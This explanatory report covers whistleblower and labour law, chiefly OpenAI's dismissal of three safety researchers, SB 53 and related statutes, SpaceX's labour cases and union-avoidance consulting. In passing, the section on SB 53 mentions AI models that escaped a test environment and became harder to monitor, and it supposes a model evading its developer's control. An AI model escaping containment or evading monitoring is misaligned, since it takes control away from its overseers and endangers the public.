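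Korbak and colleagues say they were not the source of The Information's article and do not know who was. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree to limits on models that nobody can monitor. They also deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but at that point it had not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals.

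Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He added in the letter that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still working out its policies, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

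Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, he checked in with his managers throughout, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. So he did share some materials, and the disagreement is presumably over whether he removed enough and who had approved the sharing.

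**Wang and the executive's email.** OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's inbox. She says she had been given access for recruiting, could not remove it herself, and asked the IT department to do so when she no longer needed it. Messages from her inbox and the executive's appeared together. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her did not involve METR or any other outside group, but NPR quotes her as writing that the reasons given to the three were "simply not adding up". She warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

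OpenAI says its policies are clear, but the three researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. They argue that if conduct considered normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone still at the company has to guess what is allowed.

### Reactions since

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Wang said OpenAI staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three, and urged the staff to "take a stand now". Forlini reported continuing controversy among the staff. The company gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

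The letter ended by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. The last recommendation included a request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. Written rules would probably help the remaining staff more than a general endorsement of openness, because employees would know in advance what they could share.

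On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information and to answer eleven groups of questions by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

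Companies do not have to answer letters from members of Congress. In August, The Next Web noted that none of several earlier letters to AI companies had yet led to a hearing or a subpoena. The three researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI. They have until about the beginning of April 2027 to file a charge with the NLRB.

### Would California's SB 53 cover them?

California's 2025 act on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies, including OpenAI, that develop models using very large amounts of computing power. The rules protect only those companies' California-based employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety ...", as Gantt quotes the act. He considers it unclear who fits that description. A critic he cites points out that it excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors, and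 employees whose work has no direct bearing on such incidents.

If they worked in California, all three researchers probably meet this test. Korbak worked on monitoring and on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni tested whether models behave as their developers intend. Wang had co-led a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An engineer who helped build Astra and noticed the same problems might have no protection, and METR's staff would have none.

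The harder question is whether SB 53 covers what they disclosed. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

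Many serious concerns fall outside that definition. Gantt gives the example of a model that encourages emotional dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes. This harm might be widespread without any single incident having 50 victims. From what is publicly known, the Hugging Face attack did not reach the threshold, though SB 53 covers risks as well as past harm. A researcher could argue that if models have already escaped from a test environment, and newer ones are harder to monitor, an uncontrolled model might one day do far more damage. OpenAI could answer that this is a general worry about AI and not a specific danger.

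An employee may therefore do better to report a breach of the act. The act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A researcher who reasonably believed that the company was monitoring its models less closely than its framework required could report that without showing that 50 lives were at stake.

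SB 53 also protects a disclosure only if it goes to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, such as a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list journalists or outside researchers such as Greenblatt as recipients.

The same limit applies to the act's bar on gagging contracts. A company may not use an internal policy, or a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement, to stop a disclosure that SB 53 protects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), written by two whistleblower lawyers, describes the bar as letting employees speak publicly. That seems too generous, since the public is not among the protected recipients. The article also criticises the act for not expressly letting whistleblowers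 recover compensation for lost income or distress, as other California laws do.

### Older California law and the federal bill

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only when they report law-breaking. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the law broken can be federal, state or local, and employees can report the breach to a government agency or inside the company.

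SB 53 slightly extended the reach of section 1102.5 by making some failures to manage AI risk unlawful. An employee who reports one internally may now be able to rely on both statutes. Section 1102.5 also applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which would help someone like Korbak. So would the California Supreme Court's 2023 holding that a report can count as a disclosure even if the recipient already knows what it contains. That case involved a bartender who complained to her employer about unpaid wages.

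The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. According to Gantt, it would cover all current and former employees and independent contractors, including those at companies that don't develop AI. They could report violations of federal law in the development or use of AI, security lapses that might let someone steal a model, and a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths required.

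A whistleblower who won under the bill could get their job back, along with lost pay, damages and legal fees. The bill would also override confidentiality agreements and agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration. It had not become law by January 2026, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

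### Does talking to outside experts count?

All three researchers could probably meet the tests for who is protected under the two California laws and the bill. But OpenAI reportedly investigated them for private contact with an outside researcher, which neither the laws nor the bill clearly protects.

| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Federal bill | Section 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Certain safety staff in California | California employees | Employees and contractors, current or former | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or managers |
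| **About what** | A breach of SB 53, or a danger of catastrophe | A breach of any law | A breach of federal law, a serious danger or a security lapse | Their interests as employees |
| **To whom** | State or federal authorities, or certain people in the company | A government agency, or certain people in the company | Government, or people in the company | Co-workers, the employer, an agency, the media and others |
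| **A private chat with an outside safety researcher** | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Only if it was part of group action over working conditions |

Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill is right to protect disclosures about dangers only when they are made to government officials or people inside the company. They argue that a broader law might let a disgruntled employee give important technical secrets to a competitor. They acknowledge that this leaves reports to the media or watchdog groups unprotected. Federal trade-secret law similarly gives employees immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who shares the same secret with an independent safety researcher, however trustworthy, risks a lawsuit or even prosecution.

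All of these rules apply awkwardly to METR because OpenAI brought it in. An employee who answers an auditor's questions on the company's instructions is doing their job rather than blowing the whistle. Whistleblower law barely addresses what happens if the company later decides that the employee answered too freely. If Altman keeps his promise of employee-like access, many more staff will be in that position.

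The researchers' defence also fits poorly with a whistleblower claim. They say they did not give outsiders any confidential information, but whistleblower law protects people for disclosing something. To use it, they would have to identify another disclosure, probably one made inside OpenAI, and show that it contributed to their dismissal. Korbak worked on finding out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. If he told his managers that this created a specific danger, or that OpenAI was breaking its published commitments, he might have a case under SB 53. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives might also support a claim. Wang's public account, which is mostly about an inbox, provides less support for one.

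California courts also let employees sue for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy without relying on a particular whistleblower statute. Gantt thinks an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might succeed with such a claim. But LawAI points out that it is hard to predict how a court will apply such a doctrine to new facts.

### What Section 7 adds

Section 7 protection does not depend on a danger of catastrophe, but it excludes managerial employees and supervisors. OpenAI might argue that Korbak was a managerial employee because he helped to make company policy, since he says he co-authored its safety strategy. It might also argue that Wang was a supervisor because she had co-led a programme, although her title alone would not make her one. The arguments would depend on how much authority Korbak actually had over policy and Wang had over other people.

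The petition and the internal campaign were both plausibly concerted activity, but they were mostly about public safety and model design, which is a weak basis for protection under the Board's existing case law. The researchers could argue that a model whose reasoning cannot be read makes their own work harder and exposes them to blame when they miss something. Their position would be much stronger if they had said so at the time.

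Section 7 offers more to the researchers' colleagues who are still at OpenAI. The October letter deals with fear of dismissal, unclear rules and sudden terminations, which are working conditions by almost any definition. If twenty OpenAI employees now signed a letter asking for written rules on outside contacts and for the reinstatement of the three, the Act would very probably protect those who were not supervisors or managers. It would not require OpenAI to grant either request.

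### How the dispute becomes one about motive

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking its rules on information, so showing that the law protects their campaign would not be enough for them to win. They would also have to show that the campaign contributed to the decision, and OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Some of the public evidence supports OpenAI. According to published accounts, the investigation began with a leak to the press, not a protest. Disappearing messages can look like an attempt to hide something, though many people use them routinely for privacy. Balesni acknowledges sharing edited materials with outsiders, and Wang acknowledges opening an email that was not meant for her. An employer could honestly regard these as breaches even if both researchers meant well.

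Other evidence suggests the opposite. Korbak says he got nothing in writing, and the three describe different reasons for decisions made at the same time. Balesni says senior people knew what he was doing. All three had also campaigned internally on the issue covered in the leaked article. That might explain why investigators looked at them first, but it could also have given executives a reason to want to dismiss them. The timing does little to settle the question, because METR's report and The Information's article appeared within days of each other.

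The best evidence about OpenAI's explanation would probably be how it treated other people. The explanation would look much weaker if OpenAI had left alone colleagues who also used disappearing messages to talk to outside researchers but had never campaigned, and stronger if it had dismissed such people before. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relayed his claim that this was normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed it. OpenAI could cite his dismissal to show that it has long punished this kind of contact, while the three researchers dismissed in 2026 could cite it as an earlier example of the same pretext.

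The choice of law may decide a close case. In a Section 7 case, OpenAI would have to show only that it would more likely than not have dismissed the researchers anyway. It might not need to prove that they leaked anything if it reasonably believed they had. California's whistleblower laws require stronger proof from employers. In *Lawson* (2022), a paint salesman said his employer fired him for reporting that his supervisor had told him to mis-tint unpopular paint. The company blamed his poor performance. The California Supreme Court ruled that an employee need only show that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. SB 53 uses the same standard.

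The phone checks also raise a legal question, because California generally forbids employers to ask employees to show them personal messages or social media accounts. OpenAI would presumably rely on the exception for material that an employer reasonably believes to be relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The checks may also have limited value as evidence, since messages that have disappeared cannot show whether someone leaked information.

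### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI's 2024 dispute with departing staff ended quickly and without a ruling. Staff had to sign exit agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreements barred them from criticising the company for life, even if they used only publicly known facts. When the terms became public in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity. The company promised not to enforce the clauses and said it would remove them from future agreements.

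The retreat came before the thirteen employees published their "right to warn" letter in June, so the letter cannot have caused it. Press coverage, and the willingness of people like Daniel Kokotajlo to risk their equity, seem to have mattered more. Collective pressure came afterwards. Lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, arguing that the agreements broke its rule against contracts that deter people from reporting to it. In August Senator Grassley asked Altman to show what OpenAI had changed, days after five other senators sent their own questions, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

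Publicity worked in 2024 partly because anyone could read the contract and see what was wrong with it. In the 2026 case, outsiders cannot read the Signal chats, the investigation file or the policies the three researchers supposedly broke. OpenAI can agree with everything their letter says about openness and still maintain that it had to dismiss them.

Bullock and Arnold note that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against genuine whistleblowers, so a former employee might win in court, but the threat of a lawsuit alone may keep most people quiet.

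### *McLaren Macomb*

Labour law offered a further argument against the exit agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had permanently laid off eleven employees during the pandemic and offered them severance pay if they kept the terms secret and said nothing to colleagues or the public that could harm the hospital's image. All eleven signed. The NLRB ruled that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful, because employees had to give up Section 7 rights to get the money. It reasoned that former employees may still want to help colleagues in a dispute or give evidence to the Board. The ruling overturned two 2020 decisions that had made such agreements much easier to defend.

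OpenAI's 2024 terms look worse than the hospital's in one respect, because OpenAI threatened to take away something its staff had already earned, whereas the hospital offered its staff money they had not yet been promised. A clause against all criticism of the company would also cover complaints about pay, workloads or the treatment of colleagues, so under the Board's reasoning, offering it to employees covered by the Act would probably have been unlawful.

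*McLaren Macomb* could therefore help a safety researcher whose criticism Section 7 does not protect. The Board looks at what the clause would forbid, so employees do not have to show that they wanted to talk about working conditions. Someone in Kokotajlo's position might have used the ruling against the clause even though his warnings were about risks to the public. But the ruling would not have let him reveal trade secrets or, in most circumstances, helped a supervisor.

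The severance ruling, *McLaren Macomb*, is now less secure. In 2024 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, upheld the order against the hospital but took no position on whether the Board had been right to overrule its earlier decisions. The following year the Board's acting General Counsel withdrew a 2023 memorandum that had interpreted the ruling broadly. Crystal Carey, the current General Counsel, wants the Board to reconsider the ruling, but it binds employers until the Board overturns it. If that happens, California employees could still make the disclosures that SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect, but they would lose one of their better arguments against a promise never to criticise the company.

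## SpaceX: staff dismissed within a day of an open letter

In June 2022 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, dismissed several employees the day after they circulated an open letter, citing their role in "conceiving, writing, and distributing" it, according to Santiago (2026), in *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*. The reason was much less in doubt than at OpenAI, where the company and the researchers it dismissed disagree about it. The NLRB took up the SpaceX case and dropped it more than three years later, before any judge had heard evidence about the dismissals.

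### The letter and the dismissals

The employees posted the letter on an internal messaging channel on Wednesday 15 June, and it soon spread online, according to AviationPros' *SpaceX Fires Employees Involved with Letter Denouncing CEO Elon Musk*. A few weeks earlier, a news report had alleged that Musk paid a flight attendant $250,000 to prevent a sexual harassment lawsuit. Musk denied the allegations and, the employees said, made light of them on Twitter.

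The letter described Elon Musk's public behaviour as a "frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". It asked executives to condemn his posts publicly and to separate SpaceX from his "personal brand" (quoted in Axios' *Reports*, 2022). It also asked the company to enforce its policy against unacceptable behaviour uniformly and to adopt a transparent process for responding to misconduct claims.

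On Thursday Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told staff by email that the company had dismissed a number of those involved. She wrote that the letter had made employees feel "uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied" because it pressed them to sign something that did not reflect their views. She called it "overreaching activism".

Published counts of the dismissals vary. Hadero and Groves (2022), in *Elon Musk broke labor laws by firing SpaceX employees for criticizing him*, count nine, based on a filing by one of the organisers, Paige Holland-Thielen. SpaceX dismissed her and four others a day after the letter, and four more people in July and August. Only eight of the nine went to the NLRB and later to court. Santiago says four of those eight lost their jobs on the first day, so the ninth person was presumably dismissed that day too.

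According to Holland-Thielen's filing, SpaceX questioned dozens of employees in private meetings between the two rounds of dismissals. It allegedly told them that attorney-client privilege barred them from discussing the meetings with anyone. The last four admitted helping with the letter, and the company dismissed them too.

In a later complaint, the NLRB accused SpaceX of unlawful interrogation, surveillance and retaliation. It alleged that managers had told staff the dismissals were because of the letter, restricted others from distributing it, and threatened to dismiss people who took collective action (Eidelson and Grush, 2024, *SpaceX workers who criticized CEO Elon Musk*). SpaceX has denied wrongdoing.

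The former employees had a strong case under Section 7. Rules on harassment and the handling of complaints are working conditions, and SpaceX had cited the letter as its reason for firing them. The company could have replied that it fired them for pressuring colleagues, or that Musk's personal brand had little to do with working conditions. No judge weighed those arguments.

### More than three years at the NLRB

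SpaceX dismissed the first employees about a day after the open letter. Most of the dates below come from *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), the National Mediation Board opinion that ended the NLRB case.

| Date | Event | Months since the first dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2022 | Eight former employees file charges with the NLRB | 5 |
| 3 January 2024 | The NLRB issues a complaint against SpaceX | 19 |
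| 4 January 2024 | SpaceX sues to stop the case | 19 |
| August 2025 | The Fifth Circuit upholds an order halting the case | 38 |
| 14 January 2026 | The National Mediation Board says SpaceX comes under a different labour law | 43 |
| 6 February 2026 | The NLRB dismisses the charges | 44 |

The dismissal letter is dated 6 February, according to *US decides SpaceX is like an airline*. Some accounts date the dismissal to 9 February, when the letter became public.

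The former employees filed charges five months into the six-month filing period, and the NLRB then took more than a year to issue its complaint. It set a hearing for 5 March 2024. SpaceX argued in its lawsuit that the agency's structure is unconstitutional because the law limits the President's power to remove Board members and the agency's judges. It also objected that Board members exercise executive, legislative and judicial powers in the same proceeding.

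The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, paused the hearing. In August 2025 it held that the limits on removal were likely unconstitutional and upheld preliminary injunctions against the NLRB, according to Labor Relations Update, a blog by lawyers at Proskauer. A preliminary injunction does not settle the constitutional question, but SpaceX's injunction kept the former employees from getting a hearing.

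Other employers can make the same argument, and some, including Amazon, already have. Courts have disagreed about whether a 1932 law restricting injunctions in labour disputes bars orders like the one SpaceX obtained. The objection about Board members may matter less now that an appeals court has upheld President Trump's removal of one of them, but the objections about the agency's judges and its mixture of powers would remain. SpaceX's own suit will probably not resolve these questions. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the company's remaining appeal because the NLRB had already dropped the charges, as Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026) reports.

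SpaceX also argued, first on 30 January 2024, that it was a transport company and therefore came under the Railway Labor Act, which governs railways and airlines, rather than the National Labor Relations Act. Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's General Counsel, rejected this argument, and in March 2024 the agency postponed the question until the hearing.

President Trump dismissed Abruzzo in January 2025, and SpaceX asked the NLRB to reconsider. That April her acting successor, William Cowen, joined SpaceX in asking the Fifth Circuit to lift its stay solely so that he could put the question to the National Mediation Board, which administers the Railway Labor Act. His office said it was acting "in the interests of potentially settling" the disputes, according to Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). The NLRB's own prosecutor thus helped SpaceX obtain the opinion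 that ended the case, and no appeal appears to have revived it.

### How a rocket company came to count as an airline

Congress passed the Railway Labor Act in 1926, after repeated rail strikes, and extended it to airlines in 1936. It covers any "common carrier by air", meaning a business that offers air transport to the public, and any air carrier that carries mail for the US government. The National Labor Relations Act does not apply to employers covered by the Railway Labor Act.

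The former employees argued that Congress had never extended the Railway Labor Act to space travel and that SpaceX had no airline licence. They also said it was not a common carrier because it served only "hand-picked customers", according to Bloomberg.

The National Mediation Board rejected all of these arguments. It noted that it had overseen helicopter companies since 1957, although the 1936 law was written with airlines in mind. It had never required an airline licence, and SpaceX's launches need federal licences anyway. Rockets also pass through the same airspace as aeroplanes on their way to orbit.

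The agency pointed out that SpaceX advertises launches on its website, publishes prices for shared flights and invites anyone to email its sales team. By June 2025, SpaceX had launched payloads for more than 225 commercial customers, using standard contracts. Few people can afford a launch, but the agency said a carrier may serve a narrow market as long as it offers its services to anyone in that market. The agency had earlier applied this reasoning to a helicopter firm that flew workers and equipment for oil companies.

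The agency's answer about customers is fairly persuasive, since an airline that carries only certain kinds of freight is still a common carrier. Its treatment of rockets as aircraft is easier to dispute. A helicopter, like an aeroplane, carries people or goods through the air from one place to another, whereas a rocket passes through the air on its way to space. Congress has also passed a separate statute on commercial space launches, which suggests it does not regard them simply as a kind of aviation.

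The agency's second ground was that SpaceX carries mail, in the form of letters and care packages, to astronauts on the International Space Station under contracts with NASA. The former employees replied that these travelled only between the company and the crew, and that the packages held only what NASA's contract required. The agency relied on a 1961 ruling about a company that flew letters and cargo to remote military sites in Alaska, and said that a carrier does not need a contract with the Postal Service.

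### What the Railway Labor Act leaves out

The Railway Labor Act protects employees who form or join a union but, unlike Section 7, it does not protect non-union colleagues who sign a letter together. The SpaceX employees would have had a much clearer claim under it if they had been recruiting for a union when the company dismissed them.

The National Mediation Board runs union elections and mediates contract disputes, but it does not prosecute employers for retaliation, so a dismissed organiser generally has to sue in federal court. To get an election, a union needs support from half of the group it wants to represent, compared with 30% under the National Labor Relations Act, and that group normally includes everyone in the same line of work across the company. Workers can lawfully strike over a new contract only after lengthy mediation.

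Cozen O'Connor's *Mediation Board's Memo Shifts SpaceX's Labor Landscape* (2026) says the change makes it harder for SpaceX staff to unionise and weakens protection for organising. It adds that possible damages claims in court raise the legal stakes for the company.

SpaceX staff also lost a labour-law challenge to gag clauses when the NLRB dropped a second case against the company in December 2025. The NLRB had alleged that terms in SpaceX's severance and arbitration agreements, including confidentiality rules, were illegally coercive.

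### The lawsuit under California law

The eight former employees also have a case that does not depend on the NLRB. In 2024 they sued SpaceX and Musk in a California state court for retaliation, sexual harassment and sex discrimination. They claim that Musk ordered the dismissals and that his conduct fostered a "pervasively sexist culture" (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). SpaceX denies the allegations.

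SpaceX moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to send it to private arbitration, because all eight had signed contracts requiring it. But a federal law, the EFAA, lets people who allege sexual harassment go to court despite such a contract. SpaceX argued that the law applied only if the allegations were detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss, the usual early test of whether a lawsuit can proceed.

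On 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit disagreed, two to one, holding that the employees needed only to assert that harassment had occurred. It also kept their retaliation claims in court. The dissenting judge warned that employees could now escape arbitration merely by labelling a dispute sexual harassment. The court did not decide whether SpaceX had harassed anyone or dismissed the employees unlawfully, so their case is still at an early stage more than four years after the letter.

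Few AI safety researchers could use this route. Someone dismissed over a letter about rushed testing would usually have no harassment to allege, and would probably have to go to arbitration if their contract required it. An NLRB case avoids arbitration because the agency, not the employee, brings the case. The whistleblower bill before Congress would also avoid arbitration.

### Are xAI's staff now outside the NLRB's reach?

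SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the chatbot Grok, effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The acquisition took effect less than three weeks after the National Mediation Board's opinion and four days before the NLRB's dismissal letter. In May, Musk said xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). News reports in June still called it a SpaceX subsidiary.

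No agency or court appears to have decided which labour law now covers the AI staff. The National Mediation Board's conclusion covers only SpaceX and its employees "involved in space transportation operations". The NLRB was less careful in its dismissal letter, where it wrote that it lacked jurisdiction over "the Employer". Bloomberg took the letter as a sign that the NLRB would stay out of future cases against SpaceX.

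The answer may depend on who employs the AI staff. If they work for a separate subsidiary, the National Mediation Board's usual test would apply the Railway Labor Act only if an airline or railway owns or controls the subsidiary and its staff do work that airline or railway employees traditionally do. SpaceX's ownership would meet the first condition, but training a chatbot is very different from traditional airline work.

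If the AI staff work directly for SpaceX, the company has a better argument that the Railway Labor Act covers them, because the Act applies to anyone who performs "any work as an employee" of a carrier. But in a 1963 case, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the Act to Pan American World Airways employees who maintained a nuclear research station, because it found that their work had no relationship to air transport. The National Mediation Board did not apply that ruling in 2026 because nobody had argued that the eight engineers' work was unrelated to launches. A researcher who tests Grok could make that argument, though it would be harder for an engineer who writes AI software for rockets.

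SpaceX's own description of its business could help the AI staff. The National Mediation Board called the company "primarily a space launch business", but SpaceX's June 2026 share-offering documents list its main industry code as 7370, which covers computer programming and data processing. The code does not bind a labour agency, but it suggests that the company has changed since the two sides made their submissions in the summer of 2025.

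To get a ruling, an employee would have to file a charge, and the NLRB would probably consult the National Mediation Board again. If the General Counsel then declined to prosecute, no court would review the decision, so the question could stay open for years.

State law does not depend on the answer. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and SpaceX in California for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted his efforts to add safeguards to Grok and dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to brief company leaders on AI safety. The companies did not immediately comment, and no court appears to have tested his account.

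Kim probably cannot use the whistleblower rules in SB 53, California's act on frontier AI, because he lost his job before it took effect. Safety staff still at xAI in California probably can, but the act would not protect colleagues outside safety roles who signed the same letter. If the Railway Labor Act covers those colleagues, Section 7 would not protect them either. SpaceX named SB 53 among the regulatory risks facing xAI in its first share-offering document, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

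## What hired consultants and dismissals do to union campaigns

SpaceX dismissed the first organisers of its employees' letter within about a day. Employers facing a union election usually have several weeks, and many use that time to campaign against the union with help from union-avoidance consultants, who are hired to persuade staff against unionising. Google has used one such firm, IRI Consultants, and British employers hire them too, but most of the statistical research is on American union elections.

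Much of what researchers know about employers' tactics comes from *No Holds Barred* (2009), by Kate Bronfenbrenner of Cornell University. She drew a random sample of 1,004 union elections from 1999 to 2003, each with at least 50 voters, and surveyed the lead union organiser in 562 of them. According to the organisers, 75% of the employers had hired a consultant. She did not survey managers about their tactics because she thought few would admit to breaking the law, so her figures on tactics come only from the union side. They are also more than twenty years old.

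### How a counter-campaign works

The employer first works out who supports the union. In 2000 managers at Rugby Manufacturing called supervisors in on a Saturday and taught them how to identify union supporters. The supervisors then raised the union casually with staff, and the company recorded the results on a chart, according to a judge's decision that Bronfenbrenner quotes. The union lost by 48 votes to 31. A supervisor may legally notice who wears a union badge, but may not spy on union meetings or question people coercively. Organisers reported interrogation in 64% of elections.

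Next, consultants train the supervisors. Many consultants lawfully write scripts for supervisors to deliver and never speak to the workforce themselves. Employees then hear the case against the union from the person who sets their shifts and reviews their work. Because the National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors, the company can generally insist that they deliver any lawful message.

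In Bronfenbrenner's survey, 89% of employers held compulsory group meetings, more than ten on average, and 66% had supervisors talk to employees one to one at least weekly. Compulsory meetings were lawful then. *U.S. employers spend more than $1.5 billion annually on union avoidance* (Poydock, Wiggin and McNicholas, May 2026) reports that the Board ruled against them in a 2024 case about Amazon, and that employers may now hold campaign meetings only if attendance is voluntary. One-to-one talks are still lawful in themselves, but organisers said that supervisors had used them to make threats in 54% of campaigns.

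Employers' messages against unions are mostly about money and division. Some employers hand out pay slips that show union dues already deducted. Others describe the union as an outsider that would come between staff and their managers, and 30% of employers helped to set up or run a committee of employees who opposed the union. Employers also warn of strikes and closures. They may legally predict that a union will cause a site to close, but they may not threaten to close it.

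That distinction is hard to apply, because the employer who makes the prediction also decides whether it comes true. Wang and Young (2024), in *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, found that unionisation reduces a site's employment and its chance of survival, partly because companies move production elsewhere. The effects were largest where the company was probably more hostile to the union.

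Employers can also cause delay by disputing which employees belong in the bargaining unit, asking for a hearing, appealing the decision and objecting to the election result. These steps are lawful even if their main purpose is delay. In These Times' *Organizers Say New Rule Speeding Up Elections Gives Bosses Less Time* quotes Bronfenbrenner as saying that delay helps employers because they can use the time to dismiss one more worker or hold five more meetings. If an employer refuses to bargain after a union wins, the usual remedy is an order to start bargaining.

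Many employers offer small improvements. Organisers reported promises of better conditions in 46% of campaigns and unscheduled pay rises in 18%. The law bars employers from making promises in return for rejecting the union and from timing pay rises to discourage people from joining, but not from giving rises they had already planned.

### What the disclosure forms reveal

A 1959 law requires employers and consultants to report their agreements to the US Department of Labor. Employers file form LM-10 once a year. Consultants file form LM-20 within 30 days of each new agreement, naming the client and the terms, and report their yearly receipts on form LM-21.

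The law exempts "advice" from its reporting rules, and officials currently take that to mean almost anything short of direct contact with workers. A consultant who speaks to workers has to file a report, but one who writes the speech for a manager does not. *‘Double-Barreled Attacks’*, a report by LaborLab, which monitors the industry and campaigns against it, quotes a former consultant, Marty Levitt. He wrote that his firm worked alongside employers' lawyers partly to avoid the reporting rules.

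Many employers and consultants also file late or not at all. The U.S. Department of Labor received 166 employer reports about persuasion agreements in the 2021 financial year, when it would have expected as many as 900. LaborLab's *Persuader Watch for the Week of August 11, 2025* (2025) describes a California bus company that hired a consultant in September 2024. The form arrived eleven months later, after the union had lost the election by 22 votes to 23, so workers could not have looked up who was advising the employer or at what price before they voted.

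### Amazon's spending

Amazon has reported some of the largest payments to consultants. It spent nearly $4.3 million on them in 2021, according to Rutgers' *Companies like Amazon spend millions on anti-union efforts. Where's that money going?*. Some of the consultants worked at warehouses in Bessemer, Alabama, and Staten Island, New York, for about $3,000 a day (Inverse's *Amazon paid anti-union consultants $3K per day*). Spending rose to $14.2 million in 2022 (Zhang 2023, *Filings Reveal Amazon Spent Over $14 Million to Bust Union in 2022*) and fell to about $3 million in 2023, according to LaborLab (2024). Poydock and colleagues put it at $26.6 million for 2025. The filings are not always reliable. Orlando Weekly found that two of Amazon's consultants had given business addresses that do not exist.

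The Staten Island workers voted for a union in 2022 despite the consultants, but the NLRB did not order Amazon to bargain with them until the spring of 2026. An employer that loses the vote can still delay a contract for years.

National estimates are much less certain than Amazon's own filings. In *Unlawful*, McNicholas, Poydock and colleagues (2019) found about $25 million a year in reported payments to consultants. They assumed this was 7.4% of the true total, because the Labor Department had estimated in 2011 that consultants reported only that share of their agreements. This gave an estimate of $338 million a year. If consultants had reported 15%, the estimate would be $167 million.

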